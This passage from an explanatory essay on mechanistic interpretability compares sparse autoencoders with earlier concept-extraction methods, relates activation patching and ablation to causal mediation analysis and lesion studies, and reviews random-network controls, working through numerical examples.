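| Sparse autoencoder | A network computes *U* from *A*, and each row has few non-zero entries | Mostly MI |

ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanation, 2021) applies non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to activations that still record where in the image something appears. CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization, 2023) averages the activations over positions before applying NMF, so its concepts have no location.

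To see what the constraints do, take a layer with three units and a dictionary of two directions, dog = (4, 2, 0) and grass = (0, 1, 3). A photograph of a dog on a lawn gives the activation vector (4, 4, 6).

K-means requires the code to be (1, 0) or (0, 1). The squared error is 0² + 2² + 6² = 40 for dog and 4² + 3² + 3² = 34 for grass. K-means therefore assigns the photograph to grass, and the code does not record the dog.

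The NMF constraint allows any non-negative amounts in the code. The code (1, 2) reconstructs (4, 4, 6) exactly, since (4, 2, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 4, 6).

In practice each method learns its own dictionary, so K-means could add a direction for dogs on lawns. But it would need another for dogs on sand and another for cats on lawns, just as Thorpe's local code needs a neuron for every coloured shape.

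PCA has the smallest reconstruction error of any method with the same number of directions. However, it finds directions along which activations vary, so it may miss the dog's head if every picture in the class has one. It can also reconstruct negative activations, which a ReLU layer cannot produce.

Fel and colleagues compared the three older methods on ten classes of 16,000 pictures each. In the classifier ResNet50, the relative error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for K-means. PCA's directions changed a lot between subsets of the pictures, while those of K-means and NMF were much more stable. The researchers recommend NMF as a compromise.

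The paper's experiments didn't include SAEs, and the version that lists SAEs as a fourth case already cites Bricken and colleagues, so the paper is not evidence that XAI researchers got to SAEs first.

### What the SAEs of 2023 added

Cunningham and colleagues' SAE computes the codes *c* for an activation vector *x* in one step, then uses them to rebuild the vector:

*c* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*) and *x̂* = *M*<sup>T</sup>*c*.

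Each row of *M* is a direction of length one. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*(*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + …),

so the SAE pays for its errors and also for the total amount of its codes.

This penalty sets small codes to exactly zero. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and the activation vector has a component *s* along one of them. That direction's code *c* contributes (*s* − *c*)² + *αc* to the loss, which is smallest at *c* = *s* − *α*/2, or at zero if *s* is less than *α*/2. With *α* = 1, a component of 5 gets a code of 4.5 and a component of 0.4 gets a code of 0. A ReLU with a bias of −*α*/2 computes this code exactly, so the one-step encoder solves the sparse coding problem when the directions are perpendicular, but only approximates the solution when they overlap.

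Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning algorithms before settling on an SAE, partly because they wanted to use billions of activation vectors and needed a faster method. They also worried that the classic algorithms were "too strong" and might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder has about the same structure as a layer of a language model, so its ability to separate features should be closer to the model's own.

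The dictionaries were also much larger. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 directions were active on an average token, and the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the directions in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

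Having more directions than dimensions is not entirely new with SAEs. ACE, ICE and CRAFT build a dictionary for each class, and Fel and colleagues point out that the pooled dictionaries typically have more directions than the layer has units. But those methods fit each class separately, so they don't select which of all the pooled directions are present in a given picture. An SAE selects from its whole dictionary for every token. SAEs also don't need the extra directions to be interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries smaller than the activation space scored about as well on interpretability as larger ones, though they explained less of the variance.

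The interpretability scores came from an automated procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 reads passages on which a direction is active and describes the direction. GPT-3.5 then uses only that description to predict how active the direction will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five directions in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the highest score was for a direction for the number 5. On average, SAE directions scored much higher than neurons, random directions and PCA directions in early layers, but they had almost no advantage by the final layer.

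Cunningham and colleagues also used the directions to trace circuits. They started with a late-layer direction that predicts a closing bracket, removed each direction in the previous layer in turn, and recorded which removals weakened it most. They repeated this layer by layer to build a tree of causal links between directions. Concept extraction had mainly related concepts to the final label, whereas this method relates them to each other.

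The SAE's description of the activations was still incomplete. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of a small model with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

### How much contact there was

Cunningham and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field, Yun's group and Sharkey's report. They don't cite Arora or any of the other work on sparse word vectors, nor do they cite the XAI work on CAVs, ACE, ICE and CRAFT. At least one person in the wider group of researchers knew about the XAI work, since Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both the CAV paper and *Toy Models of Superposition*.

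I would therefore be too strong to call SAEs an independent rediscovery of concept extraction.

Both groups took their factorisation methods from the same older statistics, but applying NMF to images of one class is a different procedure from training an SAE on billions of tokens. SAE researchers did repeat one step that Ghorbani's group had published in 2019, when they factorised a layer's activations without labels and treated the resulting directions as concepts.

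The two lines of research have since merged. Thomas Fel, who led the work on CRAFT and the unified framework, also co-wrote two recent papers on the limits of SAEs, which treat concept extraction and SAEs as forms of dictionary learning.

### Why a dictionary of activations makes a stronger claim

Olshausen and Field's dictionary described photographs. A photograph doesn't compute anything, so a dictionary can describe it well without explaining how anything works. They also made a claim about the brain, but they could check it against the known responses of cells in visual cortex, which they hadn't used to fit the dictionary.

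An SAE is trained on data from the system it is meant to explain. Calling its directions "the model's features" implies that the network represents those features and that later layers use them. A small reconstruction error doesn't show that either is true. In Fel and colleagues' example of a St Bernard on a lawn, a grass direction may be essential for reconstructing the activations even if grass has no effect on the label. This is why ACE, ICE and CRAFT all have a second step that scores each concept's importance to the output. ACE and ICE use TCAV scores, while CRAFT measures how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for, both alone and in combination with others.

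SAE researchers need a similar test. They can test a direction by its effect on the model's output, because SAE training doesn't use that effect. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with "Bob". They tried to make it answer as if the sentence had named Vanessa instead of Bob, by setting the activations along a few directions to their values on the Vanessa sentence. This took fewer changes with SAE directions than with PCA directions, and the advantage disappeared when they trained the autoencoder without a sparsity penalty.

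The experiment is good evidence that the directions affect the output, but it doesn't show that they are the units in which the model computes, since another dictionary might work just as well. Shi and colleagues place such claims on a scale of six levels, from the presence of a feature in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features. In a later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's team wrote that they still had no clear evidence of having found the "true features", which might be only a useful abstraction.

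### When is the answer unique?

Fel and colleagues show that the methods share an objective, but they don't establish when that objective has only one solution. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) address this question in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. They treat concepts as hidden random variables that generate the activations. Such a model specifies the distribution of the concepts and the process that mixes them into activations. Extracting concepts means reversing the mixing process.

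Different models can produce the same activations. Suppose the concepts *c* are independent and normally distributed with variance one, and the activations are *z* = *Gc* for some matrix *G*. The activations are then also normally distributed, with covariance *GG*<sup>T</sup>. If *R* is a rotation, replacing *G* with *GR* gives

(*GR*)(*GR*)<sup>T</sup> = *GRR*<sup>T</sup>*G*<sup>T</sup> = *GG*<sup>T</sup>.

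A rotated set of concepts can produce the same distribution of activations, even though each new concept is a mixture of the old ones, so no amount of data could show which set is right. Sparsity can help because rotating a sparse code usually makes it dense, which rules out most of the rotated sets.

Squires and Ravikumar's main theorem generalises this argument. A translation from one set of concepts to another fits the researcher's assumptions if it keeps both the distribution of the concepts and the mixing process within their assumed families. The remaining ambiguity consists of all such translations, so the solution is unique if they only relabel the concepts. The theorem reproduces known results for dictionary learning, mixture models and independent component analysis, so it covers much of what the fields share.

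It also clarifies that each constraint on *U* is an assumption about how concepts occur in the world, so the directions are only as trustworthy as that assumption. However, the theorem assumes that we know the exact distribution of the activations. It doesn't guarantee that training an SAE on a finite sample will find the right solution, and in practice SAEs trained from different random starting points often learn different dictionaries.

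The older literature also explains a weakness in the encoder. Costa and colleagues cite results from 2014 and 2015 that guarantee recovery in one step only if the directions barely overlap. The dog and grass directions overlap because both use the second unit. If an encoder projects (4, 4, 6) onto each of them, it gets 1.2 dogs and 2.2 grasses instead of 1 and 2. Matching pursuit takes the best match first, which is grass, and subtracts 2.2 × (0, 1, 3) to leave (4, 1.8, −0.6). Projecting this remainder onto the dog direction gives 0.98, which is much closer to 1.

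Costa and colleagues built matching pursuit into an SAE and tested it on pictures of handwritten digits. It reconstructed the pictures better than four standard designs did, using the same number of active directions and half as many parameters. Handwritten digits are a simple test, but the result suggests that MI researchers can still get practical improvements from an algorithm published in 1993.

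### Concept manifolds and neural manifolds

All these methods treat a concept as a direction and its strength as an amount along that direction. This suits "mentions a dog" better than "day of the week", because the days form a cycle and don't differ in amount. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts whose values trace out a curve or surface in activation space, which they call a manifold. They say the word is "partly hope", since nobody has shown that these shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

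The researchers found such shapes for days, colours, temperatures, ages and years in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. The shapes therefore affect the model's behaviour and are not just a product of how the researchers plotted the data.

An SAE could represent a circle formed by the days of the week in several ways. It could capture the circle with a few directions that span its plane and are all used for every day. It could shatter the circle by giving each day its own direction. Or it could dilute the circle across many directions with partly overlapping ranges. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a shape took far more directions than it has dimensions. For example, some of the directions for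 calendar years followed the last digit, becoming active once every ten years, and others followed the decade.

This looks like a population code, a comparison Bhalla and colleagues also make. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described place cells in the hippocampus. Each place cell fires when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, and together the cells cover the whole space. Cells in visual cortex similarly cover the range of edge angles. Neuroscientists also speak of neural manifolds, the low-dimensional shapes that a population's activity traces out when each neuron's activity is plotted on its own axis. Concept manifolds are defined the same way, with units in place of neurons, so they are an acknowledged extension of the idea from neuroscience.

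The method for grouping directions also has a precedent in neuroscience. Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model from physics, which estimates how strongly each pair of directions tends to be active together or apart after accounting for all the others. They cite a 2006 study that applied it to a population of neurons. The method recovered the groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping directions by how closely they align did not work, because directions that cover different parts of one shape may point in quite different ways. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as a workaround, because many directions respond to several things, which blurs the groups.

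The comparison with place cells is limited because a place cell is part of the brain, whereas an SAE's directions are part of the researcher's instrument. In Llama's own activations, the days form a smooth shape, which is divided into local pieces only when an SAE decomposes the activations. The pieces also depend on the SAE's design, since some designs divide the space around the days by angle and others along straight lines. The experiment therefore shows that SAEs describe Llama with something like a population code. To find out whether Llama itself uses one, researchers would have to measure how its own units respond as the day or the year changes.

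## Are activation patching and ablation the same as mediation analysis and lesion studies?

Cunningham and colleagues used a form of activation patching when they gave a few activations the values those activations had on the sentence about Vanessa. MI researchers use this technique to find which parts of a network affect its output. They also use ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing what goes wrong.

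Activation patching measures a quantity that statisticians had already defined for causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Ablation is only analogous to the lesions that neuroscientists make in animals' brains.

### One patch, step by step

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates the technique with two prompts that differ in one name. The "clean" prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the language model GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". In the "corrupted" prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John".

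The output measure is the logit difference. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and here the difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". With invented numbers, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all its activations. The logit difference is 4.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −2.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the value saved in step 1. The later layers compute from the new value as usual, and the logit difference is 1.

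The patch raised the logit difference by 1 − (−2) = 3, half the gap of 6 between the two prompts. Repeating step 3 for other components and positions shows where the model carries information about who gave the bag.

The map covers only what differs between the prompts. Both prompts mention two people and call for a name, so a part of the network that only detects these shared features will behave the same way on both, and patching it will have no effect. The map also doesn't show what the model computes. Nanda found that the relevant information moves from the second mention of the giver to the end of the prompt in layers 7 and 8, but the patching results are consistent with the heads there copying either the giver's name or the fact that this name has appeared before.

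Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run, which can give very different results. Suppose two heads both carry the giver's name and the model needs only one of them. Restoring one head in the corrupted run then has a large effect, but corrupting one head in the clean run might only lower the logit difference from 4 to 3.5, because the other head still works. Nanda considers it much stronger evidence when restoring a single activation brings back the answer.

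### The indirect effect in mediation analysis

Judea Pearl illustrated mediation in 2001 with a drug that treats a disease but gives some patients a headache. These patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

Let *Y*(*x*, *m*) be the outcome under treatment *x* when the mediator has the value *m*. Let *M*(0) be the aspirin a patient would take without the drug, and *M*(1) the aspirin they would take with it. Then

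total effect = *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)),

natural indirect effect = *Y*(0, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)),

natural direct effect = *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)).

To measure the indirect effect, a researcher would withhold the drug but give the patient the aspirin they would have taken if they were on it. To measure the direct effect, the researcher would give the drug but keep the patient's aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug.

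In the patching experiment, the treatment is changing the corrupted prompt into the clean one, the mediator is the head's activation, and the outcome is the logit difference. The total effect is 4 − (−2) = 6. The indirect effect is 1 − (−2) = 3, which is what the patch measured. Patching in the other direction gives the direct effect, 3.5 − (−2) = 5.5.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 8.5, more than the total effect of 6, because either head is enough and so the two routes overlap. The indirect effect is therefore not the head's share of the total.

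So activation patching and mediation analysis estimate the same quantity, but it is much easier to measure in a network. Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, let alone without the drug but with the aspirin the patient would have taken because of it. They have to compare groups of patients and make assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. A researcher with a network can run every combination on the same prompt.

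### Four names and a misplaced credit

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in language models. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure indirect effects, they kept the word "nurse" but set chosen neurons to the activations those neurons had when the word was "man".

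They did the same with attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect, which surprised the researchers because the model is highly non-linear.

The name "interchange intervention" appeared in the same month, April 2020. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) swapped activations between inputs to test whether a model follows a particular algorithm. They cited earlier work on interventions by Vig's group.

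The term "causal tracing" comes from the ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" instead of using a second prompt, then restored one clean activation at a time. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

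Meng and colleagues present causal tracing as causal mediation analysis and credit both Pearl and Vig's group for the method. Yonatan Belinkov is an author of both Meng's and Vig's papers. Causal tracing extends the earlier work by corrupting the input in a new way and applying the method to stored facts.

Nanda's 2022 guide credited the ROME paper with the technique, even though Meng's group cite the earlier work where they introduce the method. A likely explanation is that the guide's readers and writers started with recent work. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular MI guides often begin their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who starts there will first meet the technique in the ROME paper.

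Later MI papers acknowledge the link to mediation analysis. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) treats activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention as one technique and cites Vig's group for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) adds "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis" as synonyms.

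The names are duplicates as far as the basic operation goes, but papers that use them often report different outcomes. Meng's group used the probability of the right answer, Vig's group a ratio of two probabilities, and Nanda the logit difference. These can give very different impressions of the same patch. If "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, the invented example looks like this:

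| Outcome | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | −2 | 1 | 50% |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 71% |
| Probability of "Mary" divided by that of "John" | 54.6 | 0.14 | 2.7 | 5% |

Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference because the effects of most patches add up on that scale, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Anyone comparing results across studies has to check the outcome measure as well as the name of the method.

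### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

A map of indirect effects shows which components matter, but Geiger's group wanted to test a complete hypothesis about how a model reaches its answer. They used a version of BERT they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word, such as "elms" and "trees". "These are elms" entails "these are trees", but negation reverses the direction, so "these are not trees" entails "these are not elms".

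A short algorithm solves the task by working out which of the two words is more general, storing the result, and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". If BERT follows this algorithm, some activation vector should hold the stored result. Replacing that vector with the one from another pair should leave the answer unchanged if the words in both pairs are related in the same way, and reverse it if they aren't.

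Geiger and colleagues picked a promising location from 36 candidates and made about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of their 2,678 examples. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which the swaps produced the predicted answers. If swaps had random effects, even one group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely. But the largest group contains under 4% of the examples, so the result supports only their claim that BERT "partially" embeds the algorithm. They may have missed larger groups, because they ran all the swaps at only one location and didn't search exhaustively for groups there.

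In 2020 they wrote that the method was not yet formally grounded. They later based it on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. In their case, the algorithm is the simple model and BERT is the detailed one.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests a hypothesis by swapping activations. The researcher specifies what each important component depends on, then replaces its activation with one from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is correct. Parts that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is correct get activations from random inputs. The researcher then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

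The methods can give conflicting results for the same hypothesis. Before its extra training on sentences with "not", Geiger's BERT scored 94.4% on pairs without the word and 2.2% on pairs with it, so "not" had almost no effect on its answers. Suppose a researcher wrongly claims that one of its vectors records whether "not" is present, and that the model uses this vector to reverse its answer.

Scrubbing would swap the vector only between examples that both contain "not" or both lack it. The answers would stay the same because the model ignores the word, so this part of the hypothesis would pass. An interchange intervention could swap the vector between an example with "not" and one without it. The hypothesis predicts that this swap reverses the answer, but the answer would usually stay the same, so the claim would fail.

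Scrubbing is better at finding what an explanation omits. Geiger's group changed one vector at a time and checked the final label, so they wouldn't notice another part of the network that made the model more confident without changing the label. Scrubbing replaces all such parts together and could reveal the resulting loss in performance.

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions both replace a model's activations with those from other inputs, but they test different things. Scrubbing tests whether the hypothesis leaves out anything important, while interchange interventions test whether the variables it includes have the predicted effects.

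### Attribution patching and the return of the gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component and position. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda proposed an approximation, attribution patching, that takes about as much compute as four runs.

Let *f*(*a*) be the logit difference on the corrupted prompt when the chosen activation has the value *a*. The exact effect of the patch is *f*(*a*<sub>clean</sub>) − *f*(*a*<sub>corr</sub>). Near *a*<sub>corr</sub>, one can approximate *f* by its tangent:

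*f*(*a*<sub>clean</sub>) ≈ *f*(*a*<sub>corr</sub>) + ∇*f*(*a*<sub>corr</sub>) · (*a*<sub>clean</sub> − *a*<sub>corr</sub>).

Subtracting *f*(*a*<sub>corr</sub>) from both sides gives

effect of patch ≈ ∇*f*(*a*<sub>corr</sub>) · (*a*<sub>clean</sub> − *a*<sub>corr</sub>),

which is the gradient multiplied by the change in activation. One run on each prompt supplies all the activations, and a single backward pass through the corrupted run supplies all the gradients.

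Suppose the activation is a single number that is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one. If *f*(*a*) = −2 + 1.5*a*, the gradient is 1.5 and the estimate is 1.5 × 2 = 3, which is exact. But suppose instead that

*f*(*a*) = −2 + 3 × ReLU(*a* − 1).

The patch still raises the logit difference from −2 to 1. But the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the component looks irrelevant.

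Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidate components and then checking the best ones with real patches. This will expose a component that only looks important, but nobody will check an important one that scores zero, so missing a component is the more serious error. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces of the network, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

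Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that hide important components in this way. They changed the method to reduce both and showed how to bound the probability that it had still missed an important component.

The formula is closely related to a standard saliency method from XAI, gradient times input. For a network with output *F*, that method gives each input number *x*<sub>*i*</sub> the score

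*x*<sub>*i*</sub> × ∂*F*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub>.

This is a tangent estimate of how far the output would fall if *x*<sub>*i*</sub> were zero. Attribution patching would give the same value with the opposite sign if one patched a zero into the input.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, corrects the error from using a single tangent. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input *x*′ to the real input *x*:

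score = (*x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*′<sub>*i*</sub>) × (average of ∂*F*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub> along the line).

The scores for all the inputs add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). The same calculation works on an internal activation. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 0 between 0 and 1 and 3 between 1 and 2. The average gradient is 1.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives 3, the exact effect of the patch. The result is always exact when a single activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one and the prompt stays fixed. But each activation then needs its own series of runs, so the method loses most of its speed advantage.

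Nanda began the project at Anthropic and gives much of the credit to his team there. The team included Olah, who had wanted to set mechanistic interpretability apart from saliency maps but helped bring their mathematics into it.

Three differences remain, two of them matters of degree. Attribution patching scores internal components, but Vig and colleagues had already noted that researchers could in principle compute saliency for internal representations. Attribution patching also compares two inputs, as integrated gradients does. But the baseline for integrated gradients is often something like a black image, so its scores concern everything in the picture, while a pair of prompts that differ in one name isolates the effect of that name.

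The third difference matters most. An attribution-patching score estimates the effect of a particular intervention, and the researcher can carry out that intervention to check the estimate. This addresses some of the distrust of saliency maps, which grew after tests showed that certain maps barely changed when researchers randomised the network's weights. XAI researchers can also check a map by blanking out pixels, so the advantage comes from how MI researchers use gradients, not from the gradients themselves.

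### Ablation, silencing and lesions

Ablating a component usually means replacing its activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input. Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that some people also call this activation patching, and that researchers disagree on how to do it. Some substitute zeros and others add noise.

The choice of replacement value can change the result a lot. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on the current prompt and 4 on an average prompt, and each point of activation adds one point to the logit difference. Setting the activation to zero lowers the logit difference by 5, while setting it to its average lowers the difference by 1. The drop of 5 includes the 4 points the unit adds on an average prompt, so only the drop of 1 reflects what the unit adds on this prompt in particular.

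Neuroscientists can destroy a piece of tissue permanently, which is called a lesion, or silence it temporarily. In zebra finches, the two methods gave conflicting evidence about what the tissue does. Hu and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Timothy Otchy and colleagues in which silencing a region involved in song disrupted singing immediately, while birds with permanent lesions in the region sang badly for a time and then recovered.

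Otchy's group attributed the difference to the circuits that normally receive input from the region. Suddenly removing that input disrupts these circuits, so the birds sing badly even if the region isn't essential for song. A researcher who had only silenced the region would have overestimated its role. Lesions can cause researchers to underestimate a region's role, since the brain may recover by performing the lost tissue's function in another way.

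Ablation in a network can also disturb later layers. If a unit's activation is never near zero in normal use, setting it to zero gives those layers an input unlike any they received in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. This is a good reason to use replacement values that occur naturally, as activation patching between two real prompts does.

The opposite error, understating a component's contribution, occurs in networks too. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that when they ablated attention heads in language models, later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied between inputs. Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose a head contributes 3 points to a logit difference of 4. If ablating it causes a later head that had contributed nothing to add 2 points, the logit difference falls only to 3, and the ablated head appears to contribute 1 point.

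Testing components together can reveal this kind of redundancy. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, activity there soon returned to its previous pattern. When they silenced both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The experimenters had to silence both sides to show that either one could maintain the plan and restore the other.

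How much this matters in a network depends on the task. In the experiments on gender bias, Vig's group added up the effects of changing each attention head separately and compared the sum with the effect of changing all the heads together. The two differed by at most 11.3%, so those heads acted mostly independently. A researcher studying a different behaviour would need to repeat the check.

### What a network allows that a brain does not

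A researcher can completely undo an ablation in a model because the weights haven't changed. The next run on the same prompt will start from the same state, so any difference in the output must come from the ablation. A physiologist, by contrast, compares different trials or different animals, and each trial may change the animal.

A researcher can also separate self-repair from the effect of the ablated component. In the example above, they would ablate the head and hold all later components at their original activations. The logit difference would then fall from 4 to 1, so the head's direct contribution is 3 points. Letting the later components respond brings the difference back up to 3, so self-repair adds 2 points. Meng's group similarly froze some of the network's components to find out whether a restored activation acted through them. In a lesion study, a physiologist cannot make every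 downstream neuron behave as it would have without the lesion.

Ablation still has problems despite these advantages. Rerunning a model exactly doesn't show which replacement value is right, and a component whose removal damages the output may be doing any of several jobs. Neuroscientists ran into the second problem even when they applied their methods to a microprocessor, whose design is fully known.

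Self-repair also resembles the finches' recovery less than its name suggests. It happens within a single run of a network whose weights are fixed, so the network learns nothing, whereas the finches recovered over time, in tissue that could change. The closest equivalent in machine learning would be to delete a component permanently and then continue training the network. If performance returned, the network would have learned to do without the component, but the original network may still have depended on it.

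## Did mechanistic researchers miss earlier warnings about random networks and weak baselines?

If a method produces a convincing explanation of a network that has learned nothing, an equally convincing explanation of a trained network is little evidence of what training achieved. By 2021, researchers in brain imaging, XAI and NLP had all published some version of this warning. SAEs became popular in MI in 2023, and in 2025 researchers found what looked like the same problem with them. Some critics have concluded that MI researchers don't read outside their own field.

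Here, researchers count as having missed a warning if it was published before they introduced their method, it applies to that method, and they neither cited it nor ran the control it calls for in the papers introducing the method. Researchers who ran the right control did not miss the warning, even if they never read it.

### The warnings, from 2009 to 2021

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found voxels in the fish whose activity appeared to predict the emotional situations. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from this study.

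The analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. Suppose a scan has 8,000 voxels, and a researcher accepts any result that chance would produce once in 1,000 tests. About eight voxels will then pass by chance, whether the scan is of a living person or a dead fish. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. That gives about 0.000006, which would normally rule out all eight.

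Other problems in brain imaging were harder to fix. A 2016 study showed that widely used procedures inflated the false-positive rate, and in 2020 research groups got different results when they used the same data to answer the same question.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo, Been Kim and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working backwards. In the other they retrained the network on shuffled labels, so that it couldn't learn how the images related to their true labels. A map that explains the network's decision should change a great deal in both tests. Maps made from plain gradients did, but some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same maps as before. Much of what they highlighted was edges in the photograph,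 which an edge detector can find without using the network.

NLP researchers developed two controls for probes. In one, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman (2018) fitted probes to both trained networks and frozen networks with random weights. Probes on the random networks did surprisingly well at tasks such as identifying parts of speech, as long as they had plenty of labelled examples. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which words are usually nouns. With fewer examples, probes on the trained networks did better.

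John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) kept the trained network and scrambled the task. Their control tasks, the source of the NLP sense of "selectivity", give each word an arbitrary label that it keeps wherever it appears, so "dog" might always belong to class 7. One layer of the language model ELMo gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech than another, but the second layer was much more selective.

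Running a probe on a random network tests whether training the network improved the probe's accuracy, and a control task tests whether the probe learned the task by itself. A probe can pass either test and fail the other.

The last warning concerns how researchers name directions. They usually collect the sentences on which a unit or direction is most active and look for what those sentences have in common. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT. The top sentences often shared a theme, but the theme changed when the researchers drew sentences from a different dataset. Random directions also had coherent top sentences, probably because similar sentences lie close together in activation space, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

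### The control that Anthropic ran in 2023

Anthropic's first SAE paper included a random-network control. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer language model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Shuffling keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement, so any difference between this SAE and the one trained on the original model must come from structure the original model had learned.

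Many directions in the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

An appendix complicates this conclusion. When a member of the team scored directions by hand, without knowing where they came from, the trained model's directions scored higher. But the shuffled model had the higher median on an automated score, which measured how well Claude could predict a direction's activations from a description of it.

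The single-token directions explain the result. A direction that is active only on "span" is easy to describe, and its activations are just as easy to predict. Among the remaining directions, those from the trained model scored higher than those from the shuffled model, which scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. The manual comparison somewhat favored the trained model, because up to 3 of its 14 points depended on whether a direction made sensible next tokens more likely, and a direction can hardly do that when the output weights are shuffled.

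Bricken and colleagues did not miss the warning about random networks, since they ran the control and found that one of their own measures failed it. To guard against the illusion that Bolukbasi's group had described, they also scored each direction on passages from the whole range of its activations, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper appeared a few weeks earlier, had compared SAE directions with random directions in the same model, another control that Bolukbasi's result calls for.

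### The same failure in larger models

The failure of the automated score appeared only in an appendix, and researchers kept using such scores to judge SAEs on much larger models. Fifteen months later, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested these scores on open language models in the Pythia family, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

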